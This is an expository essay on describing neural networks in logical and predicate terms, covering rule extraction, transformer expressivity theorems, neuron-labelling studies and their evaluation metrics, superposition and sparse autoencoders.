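### A unit that counts

Suppose a unit has 15 inputs, each on or off, and fires when at least 8 of them are on. Suppose also that a description may only be a list of conjunctions joined by "or", such as "inputs 1 to 8 are all on, or inputs 1 to 7 and 9 are all on, or …". When exactly 8 inputs are on, some conjunction on the list must be true. That conjunction has to mention all 8, because otherwise it would stay true after an unmentioned one went off and the unit stopped firing. Each set of 8 inputs therefore needs its own conjunction, so the list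 has at least 6,435 entries. For a unit that needs 16 of 31 inputs, it has about 300 million. A language that includes the phrase "at least 8 of" can describe the first unit in one line.

Nesting "and", "or" and "not" inside one another shortens the description. A circuit can add up the 15 inputs in binary and check whether the total reaches 8, using roughly a hundred of these operations. But most of them compute values, such as the carry digit of a partial sum, that match no property anyone would name. Keeping the circuit small also requires deeper nesting as the number of inputs grows. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) cites a 1984 proof that circuits of fixed depth cannot compute a majority vote unless their size grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs.

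The counting phrase works only because all 15 inputs have the same weight, which training rarely produces. Suppose inputs A, B, C and D have weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the unit fires when the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 4. A and D together make it fire, but B and D do not, so no rule of the form "at least M of these four" is correct. The exact rule is "A and any other, or B and C". With 15 slightly different weights, there can again be thousands of combinations that just reach the threshold. The inequality 3A + 2B + 2C + D ≥ 4 is short and exact, but it only restates the unit's weights and threshold.

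### Rule extraction in the 1990s

In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a six-step method that makes the weights equal enough for counting rules to apply.

1. Sort each unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete the groups that never affect whether the unit fires.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds to repair some of the damage.
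5. Write each unit as a rule about how many inputs in each group are active.
6. Simplify the rules, where possible, to the form "at least M of these N".

If the method puts the weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 into one group with an average of 2, the rule becomes "at least two of the four". This rule is right in 14 of the 16 possible cases and wrong when only B and D, or only C and D, are active. The approximation is good when weights fall into clusters. Towell and Shavlik's networks suited the method because they were built from rules before training.

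Mark Craven and Shavlik introduced a method in 1996 that ignores the weights. It can run the network on any input, and it grows a decision tree that imitates the network's classifications. At each branch it chooses the test that best separates the network's classes, and this test may have the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". When too few training examples reach a branch, the method generates similar ones and uses the network to classify them. It extends the tree where the estimated gain in agreement with the network is largest, until the tree reaches a size limit. The tree can predict the network's output well, but it does not describe any activation vector.

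### Rules for attention features

Both methods suit a network with a fixed list of named inputs. A language model takes text of varying length as input, and its *attention heads* move information between tokens. At each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of vectors from those tokens.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Their features are directions that sparse autoencoders had found. For each feature in a head's output, they searched for pairs of input features, one at an earlier token and one at the current token, that together activate it. Because 24,576 input features form about 600 million pairs, they kept only the 100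 earlier-token features that contribute most to the output feature and, for each of these, the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. They describe three kinds of rule.

- A *skip-gram* rule requires one feature to follow another at any distance. For example, one output feature activates at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An *absence* rule names something that suppresses the feature. One feature activates at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" has appeared.
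- A *counting* rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature's activation tends to be higher when "games" has appeared several times.

Absence rules arise because the attention weights must add up to 1. When the head attends from "com", the token "twitter" gets a higher score than "://" but contributes almost nothing to the feature, so it reduces the attention on "://", which would have activated the feature. This competition can also produce counting. If a head attends equally to p tokens that each add 1 to the feature and n tokens that each subtract 1, the total is (p − n)/(p + n). This is positive exactly when p > n, so a single head can compute a majority vote in one step.

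For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules joined by "or" predicted well whether the feature was active. Features in higher layers needed more rules and still scored worse. Most skip-gram features also had a distractor like "twitter", including more than a quarter of them in the first layer. Between 5 and 25 percent of the passages that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor. When Friedman and colleagues added a distracting word to the start of passages one to four times, the first-layer features they tested became less active as the number of copies grew. Anyone who labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most can easily miss its distractor, because those passages usually don't contain it. Counting rules appeared in only a few examples.

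The scores are probably too high, because they measure only whether a feature is active and compare the passages that activate it most strongly with random passages that do not activate it at all. Random passages are rarely near misses, so making a rule too broad lowers its score only slightly. The length of the descriptions is also a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with a dictionary of 2,048 output features, so at 100 rules per feature, attention alone would need about 29 million rules.

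Some of the failures come from the form of the rules. Each rule mentions one feature per token, whereas an attention score adds up the effects of many pairs of features. The words "if" and "then" might raise the score while their positions, when far apart, lower it, and no single pair captures the combined effect. The feature that draws attention to a token can also differ from the one that supplies the content. Input features correspond directly to words only in the first layer. In later layers, a rule relates one feature to others that need their own descriptions.

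### Degrees of truth

Rules that predict only "active" or "inactive" lose the same information as the cut through the bird unit's values. Fuzzy logic is meant to keep this information by letting a predicate be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In the most familiar version, the degree of "not P" is 1 minus the degree of P, the degree of "P and Q" is the smaller of the degrees of P and Q, and the degree of "P or Q" is the larger. If a penguin is a bird to degree 0.55 and small to degree 0.1, it is a small bird to degree 0.1.

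If P is true to degree 0.5, so is "not P". When "and" takes the smaller of the two degrees, "P and not P" is also true to degree 0.5, although it is always false in ordinary logic. One can accept this for borderline cases, since something that is only doubtfully a bird is arguably both a bird and not a bird to some extent. One can also choose another rule for "and".

| Rule for "and" | "P and not P" when P is 0.5 | "P and P" when P is 0.5 |
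|---|---|---|
| Take the smaller degree | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiply the degrees | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Add the degrees and subtract 1 (0 if negative) | 0 | 0 |

The two columns have to match because the rule's only inputs in both cases are 0.5 and 0.5. So no rule that uses only the two degrees can make the contradiction false and also leave "P and P" as true as P. Probability avoids the problem because the probability of two events together depends on how they are related. If P has a probability of 0.5, "P and not P" has a probability of 0 and "P and P" has a probability of 0.5.

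A network's arithmetic may fit one of these rules better than the others. A unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 computes the last rule in the table exactly, provided the inputs stay between 0 and 1. A unit with other weights computes something else. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, raise a similar issue about probabilities. If two independent events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the probability of both is 0.14. A generic network that receives these numbers can learn to combine them differently, even if its output is forced to lie between 0 and 1. We therefore need to state what an activation means before choosing a logic for it. The right rule for the penguin's 0.55 may depend on whether that number measures typicality or the clarity of the photograph.

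### Logics for transformers

Instead of extracting rules from one network, one can ask which logic is rich enough for every network of a given design. Logicians describe sets of strings using formulas whose variables stand for positions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, give this example:

∃i [b(i) ∧ ∃j (j ≤ i ∧ a(j))]

It means "some position i holds a *b*, and some position j no later than i holds an *a*", which is a skip-gram rule. *First-order logic* has two quantifiers, "for some position" and "for every position". Merrill and Sabharwal add a third, M, which means "for at least half of the positions". If the 15 inputs of the counting unit form a string, the unit's rule is M i. on(i), since at least half of 15 means at least 8. With M, the logic can also describe a run of *a*'s followed by an equally long run of *b*'s, as a string in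 which at least half the symbols are *a*, at least half are *b*, and no *b* comes before an *a*.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for every transformer meeting three conditions, some sentence in first-order logic with majority gives the same answer on every input, whatever its length. The transformer must give a yes-or-no answer, keep the same weights for all input lengths, and compute with a number of digits that grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The result does not cover the converse, and they believe that many sentences in this logic correspond to no transformer.

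The assumption about digits matters because a head that attends equally to n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n. With a fixed number of digits, this weight rounds to zero once n is large enough, and the head can no longer count. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) restates a theorem by Li and Cotterell about such fixed-precision transformers. If each token attends only to earlier tokens and the model has no information about position, these transformers match a logic that can relate positions only by "at some earlier position". This logic is weak. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that a formula read from just after the end of a string can express that an *a* has occurred somewhere, but not that the last symbol is an *a*.

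Other results concern *hard attention*, in which a head attends to exactly one token. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that transformers with hard attention recognise exactly the *star-free* languages when, again, they attend only to earlier tokens and have no information about position. These languages are the sets of strings definable from single symbols by joining strings together and using "or" and "not", without an operator for unlimited repetition. "Contains an *a* and later a *b*" is star-free, but "contains an even number of *a*'s" is not. Adding information about position lets these transformers recognise more languages. The theorem describes an idealisation, because the models people use have soft attention, which spreads its weight over many tokens.

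| Transformer | Logic | What the theorem establishes | Can express "at least half are on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, earlier tokens only, no position information | Linear temporal logic (star-free languages) | Exact match | No |
| Soft attention, fixed precision, earlier tokens only, no position information | Temporal logic with only "at some earlier position" | Exact match | No |
| Soft attention, digits growing with the logarithm of length | First-order logic with majority | Every transformer has a sentence | Yes |

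All three results are about a single pass over the input. Current language models often write out intermediate steps and read them back before answering, which Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not cover. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that these steps raise the limits considerably. If the number of steps is polynomial in the input's length, one type of transformer recognises exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

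### From a bound to a trained network

A bound of this kind applies equally to a model trained on French, a model with random weights and a model that rejects every input. Each model can be described by a sentence in the logic, but the theorem does not identify which one. The proofs construct the sentence or circuit by reproducing the network's arithmetic piece by piece, so for a large model the result would be a copy of the weights in a less convenient notation.

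Even a short description of a network can be useless. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the answer of any transformer covered by their theorem equals one binary digit of the result of a single integer division. But the two integers depend on the transformer and its input, so all of the network's computation goes into finding them.

Real networks can also succeed at tasks where a bound suggests they will fail. Chiang and colleagues, in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), relate fixed-precision transformers to a logic with counting quantifiers that cannot express a run of *a*'s followed by an equally long run of *b*'s. Yet researchers have trained transformers to recognise three equal runs, which is harder. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that the limit takes effect only when inputs are too long for the available precision, at about 100 million tokens for a common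 16-bit number format. A network may also fail at a task that its architecture allows, because training may never reach the necessary weights.

Friedman and colleagues note that the theorems give no method for extracting the rules a given model has learned, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theorems to trained models a central challenge. The theorems are more useful for choosing a language in which to describe a network. A head that takes a majority vote has no short exact description in skip-gram rules, so extracting only those rules should produce errors wherever heads do counting. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest first-order logic with majority as a language for programs extracted from transformers, because it is expressive enough and each part of a sentence states a condition on the input. They leave open how to find such a sentence and whether people could read it.

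### A semantics for vectors

The semantics of Giunti and Garavaglia keeps the network's numbers and treats each one as the value of a property. It interprets a weight matrix as a set of implications of various strengths, which describe what happens to the properties when a layer transforms the vector. For example, the two positions of a vector might stand for "feathered" and "lays eggs", and both might imply "is a bird", with strengths 0.7 and 0.2. An animal with the values 0.9 and 0.8 then gets 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.79 for "is a bird". If the two positions imply different properties, those properties combine into a new one distinct from both, but the semantics does not determine which property it is.

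Giunti and Garavaglia apply this to attention. The scores from one token to others are all values of a single property, characteristic of the head, and the head's output has the same properties as the vectors it adds up. The analysis does not depend on which function turns scores into weights, so it would also cover designs that use a different function.

People need not have words for the properties. Their earlier paper, *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), allows features that nobody can interpret directly and that change from one stage of processing to the next. A follow-up, *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), likewise uses "concept" to mean a functional role, which need not match a human category. The semantics therefore specifies the form of a translation, but not its vocabulary or what would make it correct.

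Giunti and Garavaglia do not test the semantics on a trained network, and the formal rules of the semantics exclude very little. For example, one could give the property "is a token" to every position that holds a number in every vector and matrix. The property implies itself, and combining it with itself leaves it unchanged, so this interpretation satisfies all the rules even though it is worthless.

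Trained systems can also satisfy rules without learning the intended concepts. Marra and colleagues imagine a network that labels three images of digits and learns only that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. They also discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. The mistake stays hidden until someone reuses the system's concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

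The semantics also has difficulty with the residual stream. Giunti and Garavaglia hold that the running total takes on the properties of the output just added. If that output is all zeros, the vector stays the same but all its properties may change, and no measurement of the vector could detect this. Interpretability researchers usually assume instead that the earlier contents stay in place for later layers to read. Assigning properties to positions is also awkward in a space that can be rotated without changing the computation, since each rotation would presumably need new properties. To test the semantics, someone would have to assign properties to the positions of a trained model on independent evidence, use them to predict how changing one value affects the output, and compare the prediction with the result.

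## Labelling studies that give each unit a predicate

Giunti and Garavaglia's semantics does not specify which property each position of a vector stands for. In labelling studies, researchers try to determine this by measurement, one unit at a time. They record which inputs activate a unit, look for a word or phrase that is true of those inputs and false of others, and label the unit with it. This is the most literal way to turn a network into predicates, because the inputs that activate the unit become the predicate's extension.

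### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated this labelling for image networks. Each unit in the networks they studied applies the same calculation at every position in a picture, so it produces a coarse map of activations instead of a single number. They compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images whose pixels are labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The algorithm has five steps.

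1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the unit's region and the concept's region, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. Both counts run over the whole collection.
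5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is called *intersection over union*, or IoU. It is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so the unit's region covers about 5,000. If lamps cover 8,000 pixels and 2,000 of these lie in the unit's region, the two regions together cover 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels. The score for "lamp" is 2,000 / 11,000, or 0.18. The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient by comparison, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8 percent of each lies in the other.

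The fixed threshold puts broad concepts at a disadvantage. If sky covers 100,000 pixels and a unit's 5,000-pixel region lies entirely within it, the score for "sky" is only 5,000 / 100,000 = 0.05. A concept that covers 5,000 pixels would score higher if it shared just 600 of them with the unit's region.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image patches that activated each unit most strongly and asked whether the label described most of them. They counted only units that people had already described consistently. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. Even when a label fits, its intension can be doubtful. For one unit, the algorithm chose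 "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units were the right things to label. They randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer, which preserves all the information, and labelled the new axes. They found 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than they had with the original units, so the units in that layer matched nameable concepts far better than arbitrary directions did.

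### Logical formulas as labels

A unit that responds to both rivers and lakes gets a poor score for either word. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for combinations of Broden's concepts using AND, OR and NOT. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used a *beam search*, which keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each by one concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best results and repeats. For one unit, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16.

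The average IoU over the 512 units of an image network's last convolutional layer rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this gain is automatic, because allowing longer formulas gives the search more chances to fit. The average is also still low, since two regions of equal size with a score of 0.099 share about 18 percent of their area. But some of the longer formulas clearly correct the shorter ones. The single-concept label for one unit was "bullring", with a score of 0.05, while the ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to most kinds of sports field.

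Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31 percent were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated even though the pictures had something in common. For example, "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a unit that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formula approximates the set of pictures that activate the unit (its extension), but a person has to look at the pictures to identify the property they share (its intension).

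They also labelled a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many of its units followed crude rules about single words. The more easily a unit could be described, the less accurate the network tended to be when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). A short formula that fits a unit well may therefore be a sign that the unit has learned a shortcut.

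Mu and Andreas used the *copy-paste test* to check whether a formula helps people predict the network's mistakes. They chose units that contributed strongly to a particular answer and edited inputs by hand to satisfy or violate the units' formulas. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed to the answer "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". In the sentence network, one unit responded to "nobody" and contributed to the answer "contradiction". The network wrongly classified "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as contradicting the statement that three women are preparing a meal.

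These examples show that someone can use the formulas to predict what will fool the network. They are weaker evidence about the units, because editing a picture changes the activations of many units at once. The blue-water edit also fooled several networks that Mu and Andreas had not labelled, and they infer that all the networks had learned the same bias from the training images. If so, the formula pointed to a bias in the data, whether or not this unit caused the error.

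### Weak activations

Both methods discard 99.5 percent of a unit's activations before looking for a label. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) sorts each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searches for the best three-concept formula for each range. It reports that the network uses several of these ranges to make decisions, so the weaker activations are not just noise.

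Some units respond to related things across the ranges. One responds to streets at every level, but in more specific settings as its activation rises. Other units have unrelated labels in different ranges, such as one whose labels involve a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 percent of units to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31 percent for the strongest activations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since unrelated concepts are more likely to appear in five formulas than in one, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgments are subjective. Still, a label based on a unit's strongest activations clearly gives little information about what the unit responds to at lower levels.

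The lowest activation ranges mostly have no useful label. Their formulas tend to be lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and labelling an untrained network produces the same kinds of formula. La Rosa and colleagues call these ranges *unspecialized*.

| Range of activation | Average IoU | Units for which the range is unspecialized |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
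| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

IoU scores are highest for the least informative labels because large regions overlap by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40 percent of the pixels would have an IoU of 0.25. An IoU is hard to interpret without the score that a random region of the same size would get.

### One unit and several corpora

A label also depends on which inputs the researcher uses, because the same unit can seem to have a different clear meaning in each collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single units in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the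 same unit began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most activated a unit, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for units, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the randomly drawn sets. Like unit 221, other units often had more than one pattern, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four collections.

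Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and nearby sentences within a region resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to have something in common even if the direction itself has no meaning. In a different collection, the sentences furthest along the same direction lie elsewhere in the space and have something else in common.

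The result for random directions seems to conflict with Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, in which random axes did much worse than units. Bau and colleagues' test was stricter, since it required a match with a fixed list of concepts over a whole collection of images, while the annotators could accept any pattern in ten sentences, including a shared sentence length. The networks also differ, as BERT's last layer reads out a transformer's residual stream, whose axes have no special role.

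Units that promote one particular next token may be safer to label than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that these units should behave consistently across contexts. It uses a corpus assembled from many smaller ones, and each unit's top examples come from at least two of them. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a unit reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Testing a label on several corpora reduces this problem.

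### Sentences written by language models

Labels written by a language model have largely replaced fixed lists of concepts. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL, an older model. For each unit, GPT-4 read passages along with the unit's activation on each token and wrote a short description, such as "years, specifically four-digit years". Given only this description and some text, it then predicted the unit's activation on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

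Writing labels as sentences removes the need for a list like Broden, since a sentence can mention any concept. The method also keeps some of the gradation in a unit's activity, because it predicts a number for each token. However, only about 1,700 units, or 0.6 percent, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described the explanations as imperfect. Researchers now also apply the procedure to directions from sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its version could label 1.5 million of these directions in GPT-2 for 1,300 dollars, compared with about 200,000 dollars for earlier methods.

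Labels written in ordinary English can be ambiguous. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use the label "years between 2000 and 2003". It is unclear whether this includes 2000 and 2003, so a researcher must decide what the label means before testing it. The paper treats each label as a set of strings that a researcher can sample. A label can then fail by covering strings on which the unit is inactive, or by missing strings on which it is active.

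One study tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. The unit was active on 64 percent of the strings that its label covered (the label's *precision*), and the label covered 50 percent of the strings on which the unit was active (its *recall*). One unit labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Random pairings of units and labels scored zero, so the labels contained some information. But these were the best-scoring labels in the collection, and users would have expected far fewer errors.

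The original score misses such errors because it is based on ten passages, five that activated the unit strongly and five drawn at random from GPT-2 XL's training text. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but this affects the score only if one of the passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, there is about a 0.5 percent chance that at least one of the five random passages will, so the label can easily get a perfect score.

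Part of the gap may come from the stricter test. Bills and colleagues intended a high score to mean that the label accounts for most of the unit's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted a unit as active whenever its value was above zero. La Rosa and colleagues found that weak activations in image networks can have different content from strong ones. A label could therefore be right about a unit's strongest activations and still do badly on Huang and colleagues' test. But this doesn't explain why a "days of the week" unit fails to respond to "Thursday" at all.

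Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels describe anything the model uses. For example, if a unit represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its value with the one from a run with the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024. In tests like this, they found no evidence that the units had the causal role their labels suggested. A unit may contribute to the answer without being able to change it alone, especially in a distributed code. Whether or not it contributes, its label would be a poor guide to editing the model by changing that unit.

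### Sanity checks for the scores

Network Dissection, human ratings and simulated activations each assess a label with a different formula, and these formulas can give conflicting results. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compare 18 such formulas in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They begin with a unit that is active on pictures of pets but not on pictures of other animals, and test it on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

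| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet" and "dog" the same score. Only IoU scores the right label highest. Oikarinen and colleagues build two tests on this example. In the *missing labels test*, they take a correct concept and remove a random half of the inputs it covers. In the *extra labels test*, they add random inputs until the concept covers twice as many. Both changes make the concept worse, so a sound measure should give it a lower score. They require the score to drop for more than 90 percent of units, both in real networks and in idealised cases where the unit matches the concept exactly.

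Five of the 18 measures pass: IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Asking people whether a label fits the strongest examples in effect measures recall, which fails the extra labels test completely. Many of Network Dissection's labels could therefore have been too broad despite receiving 71 percent approval.

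Correlation passes the test when the inputs are a fair sample, detecting the extra labels for over 99 percent of real units. When half of the inputs are ones that strongly activate the unit, as in Bills and colleagues' scoring, it detects them for only 60 percent. The difference matters most for rare concepts, so labels for the rarely active directions that sparse autoencoders produce are especially vulnerable to this problem.

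Oikarinen and colleagues also tested units whose function they knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. On these units, ordinary correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, ahead of IoU and F1. They suggest that measures lose useful information when they first use a threshold to divide activations into "active" and "inactive". It is also hard to find one threshold that suits every unit.

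They present their tests as necessary conditions, and passing them is not enough. IoU passes both, yet the labels with the highest IoU in La Rosa and colleagues' study were lists of colours. The tests also cover only which inputs activate a unit, so they would not detect a label that fits those inputs perfectly but has no bearing on what the model does next.

### Graded support for propositions

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, still describe units with propositions but allow more than one per unit. They treat a unit as a reason that can count for or against many propositions to different degrees. They present this as a first step towards the propositional interpretability that Chalmers called for.

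The method starts from a finite set of situations, such as labelled images. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, so the format is still extensional. The unit's *reasons vector* lists its activation in every situation. To find how strongly the unit supports a proposition, one assigns each situation a starting probability, multiplies it by e raised to the unit's activation there, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength is half the logarithm of the ratio between the proposition's new odds and its old odds:

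strength = ½ log (odds of A after the update / odds of A before it)

Four animals from the bird table, the robin, penguin, bat and trout, have activations of 0.90, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. Their multipliers are 2.46, 1.73, 1.49 and 1.05. If each animal has a starting probability of one quarter, the odds of "is a bird" rise from 1 to (2.46 + 1.73) / (1.49 + 1.05) = 1.65. The strength of this proposition is half the logarithm of 1.65, or 0.25. Other propositions get their own strengths from the same four activations.

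| Proposition | True of | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| is a bird | robin, penguin | 0.25 |
| can fly | robin, bat | 0.18 |
| has gills | trout | −0.29 |

This view allows for polysemantic units, since a single reason can support several propositions, and it also takes weak activations into account. Hornischer and Leitgeb also offer a purely logical reading, in which a unit represents the set of situations where its activation is positive. For this unit, that set contains all four animals, so the proposition is trivially true, but the strengths still distinguish them. For a group of units, one adds the reasons vectors and calculates the strengths in the same way.

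In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, strengths were mostly low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. One unit supported "the image shows a 3" with a strength of 2.36. Hornischer and Leitgeb then used the strengths to pick the 20 units in a late layer that counted most strongly against a digit, and pushed each unit's activation to the other side of its average. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from choosing the correct digit. Pushing the network towards a chosen digit worked less often, about 60 percent of the time for most digits.

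They repeated the experiment on a small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the last layer, they shifted the five units that most strongly supported "positive" and set the five that counted most against it to their average values. This reversed 97.9 percent of the correct "positive" answers, and a similar change reversed 98.6 percent of the correct "negative" ones. These causal results are much better than those Huang and colleagues obtained for sentence labels, but the test was easier because it changed several units at once, just before the output, and the model had only two answers to choose from.

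The strengths also depend on the scale of each unit. In a layer that turns negative values into zero, doubling a unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Yet doubling the four activations above would raise the strength for "is a bird" from 0.25 to 0.5. Ranking units by strength therefore favours those with large activations. The interventions also changed each unit by an amount that grew with its activation. Applying equally large changes to other units with similar activations would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the change rather than from the propositions.

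## Sparse dictionaries of graded directions

A unit that responds to both cats and cars has no good one-word label, and the axes of a transformer's residual stream have no special role. Most researchers who want to list a network's features have therefore moved from units to directions. They describe an activation vector as a few directions chosen from a long list, each with a numerical strength. The strengths show how strongly each feature is present, which a predicate does not, and the list can contain many more directions than there are units.

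### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to show why properties end up sharing units. The input is a list x of n numbers, each standing for one property of an imagined picture or text. Each number is 0 with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m units, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

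h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores property i, and the network reads the property back along the same direction. The bias b shifts each reading up or down, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each property's importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Suppose a network has only one unit to represent two properties. It could represent only the first, or it could store the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first property is present, with a value of 0.8, the readings for the two properties are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU changes the second to the correct value, 0. If both are present at 0.8, they cancel out and the network loses both. When each property independently appears in 10 percent of inputs, both appear together in only 1 percent, whereas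 leaving out the second property would cause an error in 10 percent. Without ReLU, the false reading of −0.8 would remain, so a purely linear network never benefits from storing more properties than it has units.

With five properties and two units, the number of properties the network stored depended on sparsity. When all the properties were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. If one property has a strength of 1, reading along the directions of its two neighbours gives 0.31 each, and reading along the other two gives −0.81 each. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias reduces the positive ones.

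Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important properties and 30 units. To measure how much of a dimension each property gets, they divided the squared length of its direction by the sum of the squared projections of all the directions onto it. For a corner of the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 2/5. The measured values clustered at fractions such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. Properties that tended to occur together took directions at right angles if there was room. Otherwise, the network sometimes merged two of them into one direction and lost the difference between them.

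Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the regular shapes may be partly a product of the toy model, and they are unsure how far the results apply to real networks. More generally, a space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. A layer with a few thousand units can therefore represent far more properties than it has units, provided that few are present at once.

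### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from activation vectors alone, without anyone labelling the inputs. It is a small network with two steps and a loss:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of strengths z, one for each entry in the dictionary. The function σ keeps the strengths from being negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by their strengths, to produce the reconstructed vector ĥ. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty R(z), often the sum of the strengths, weighted by α. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

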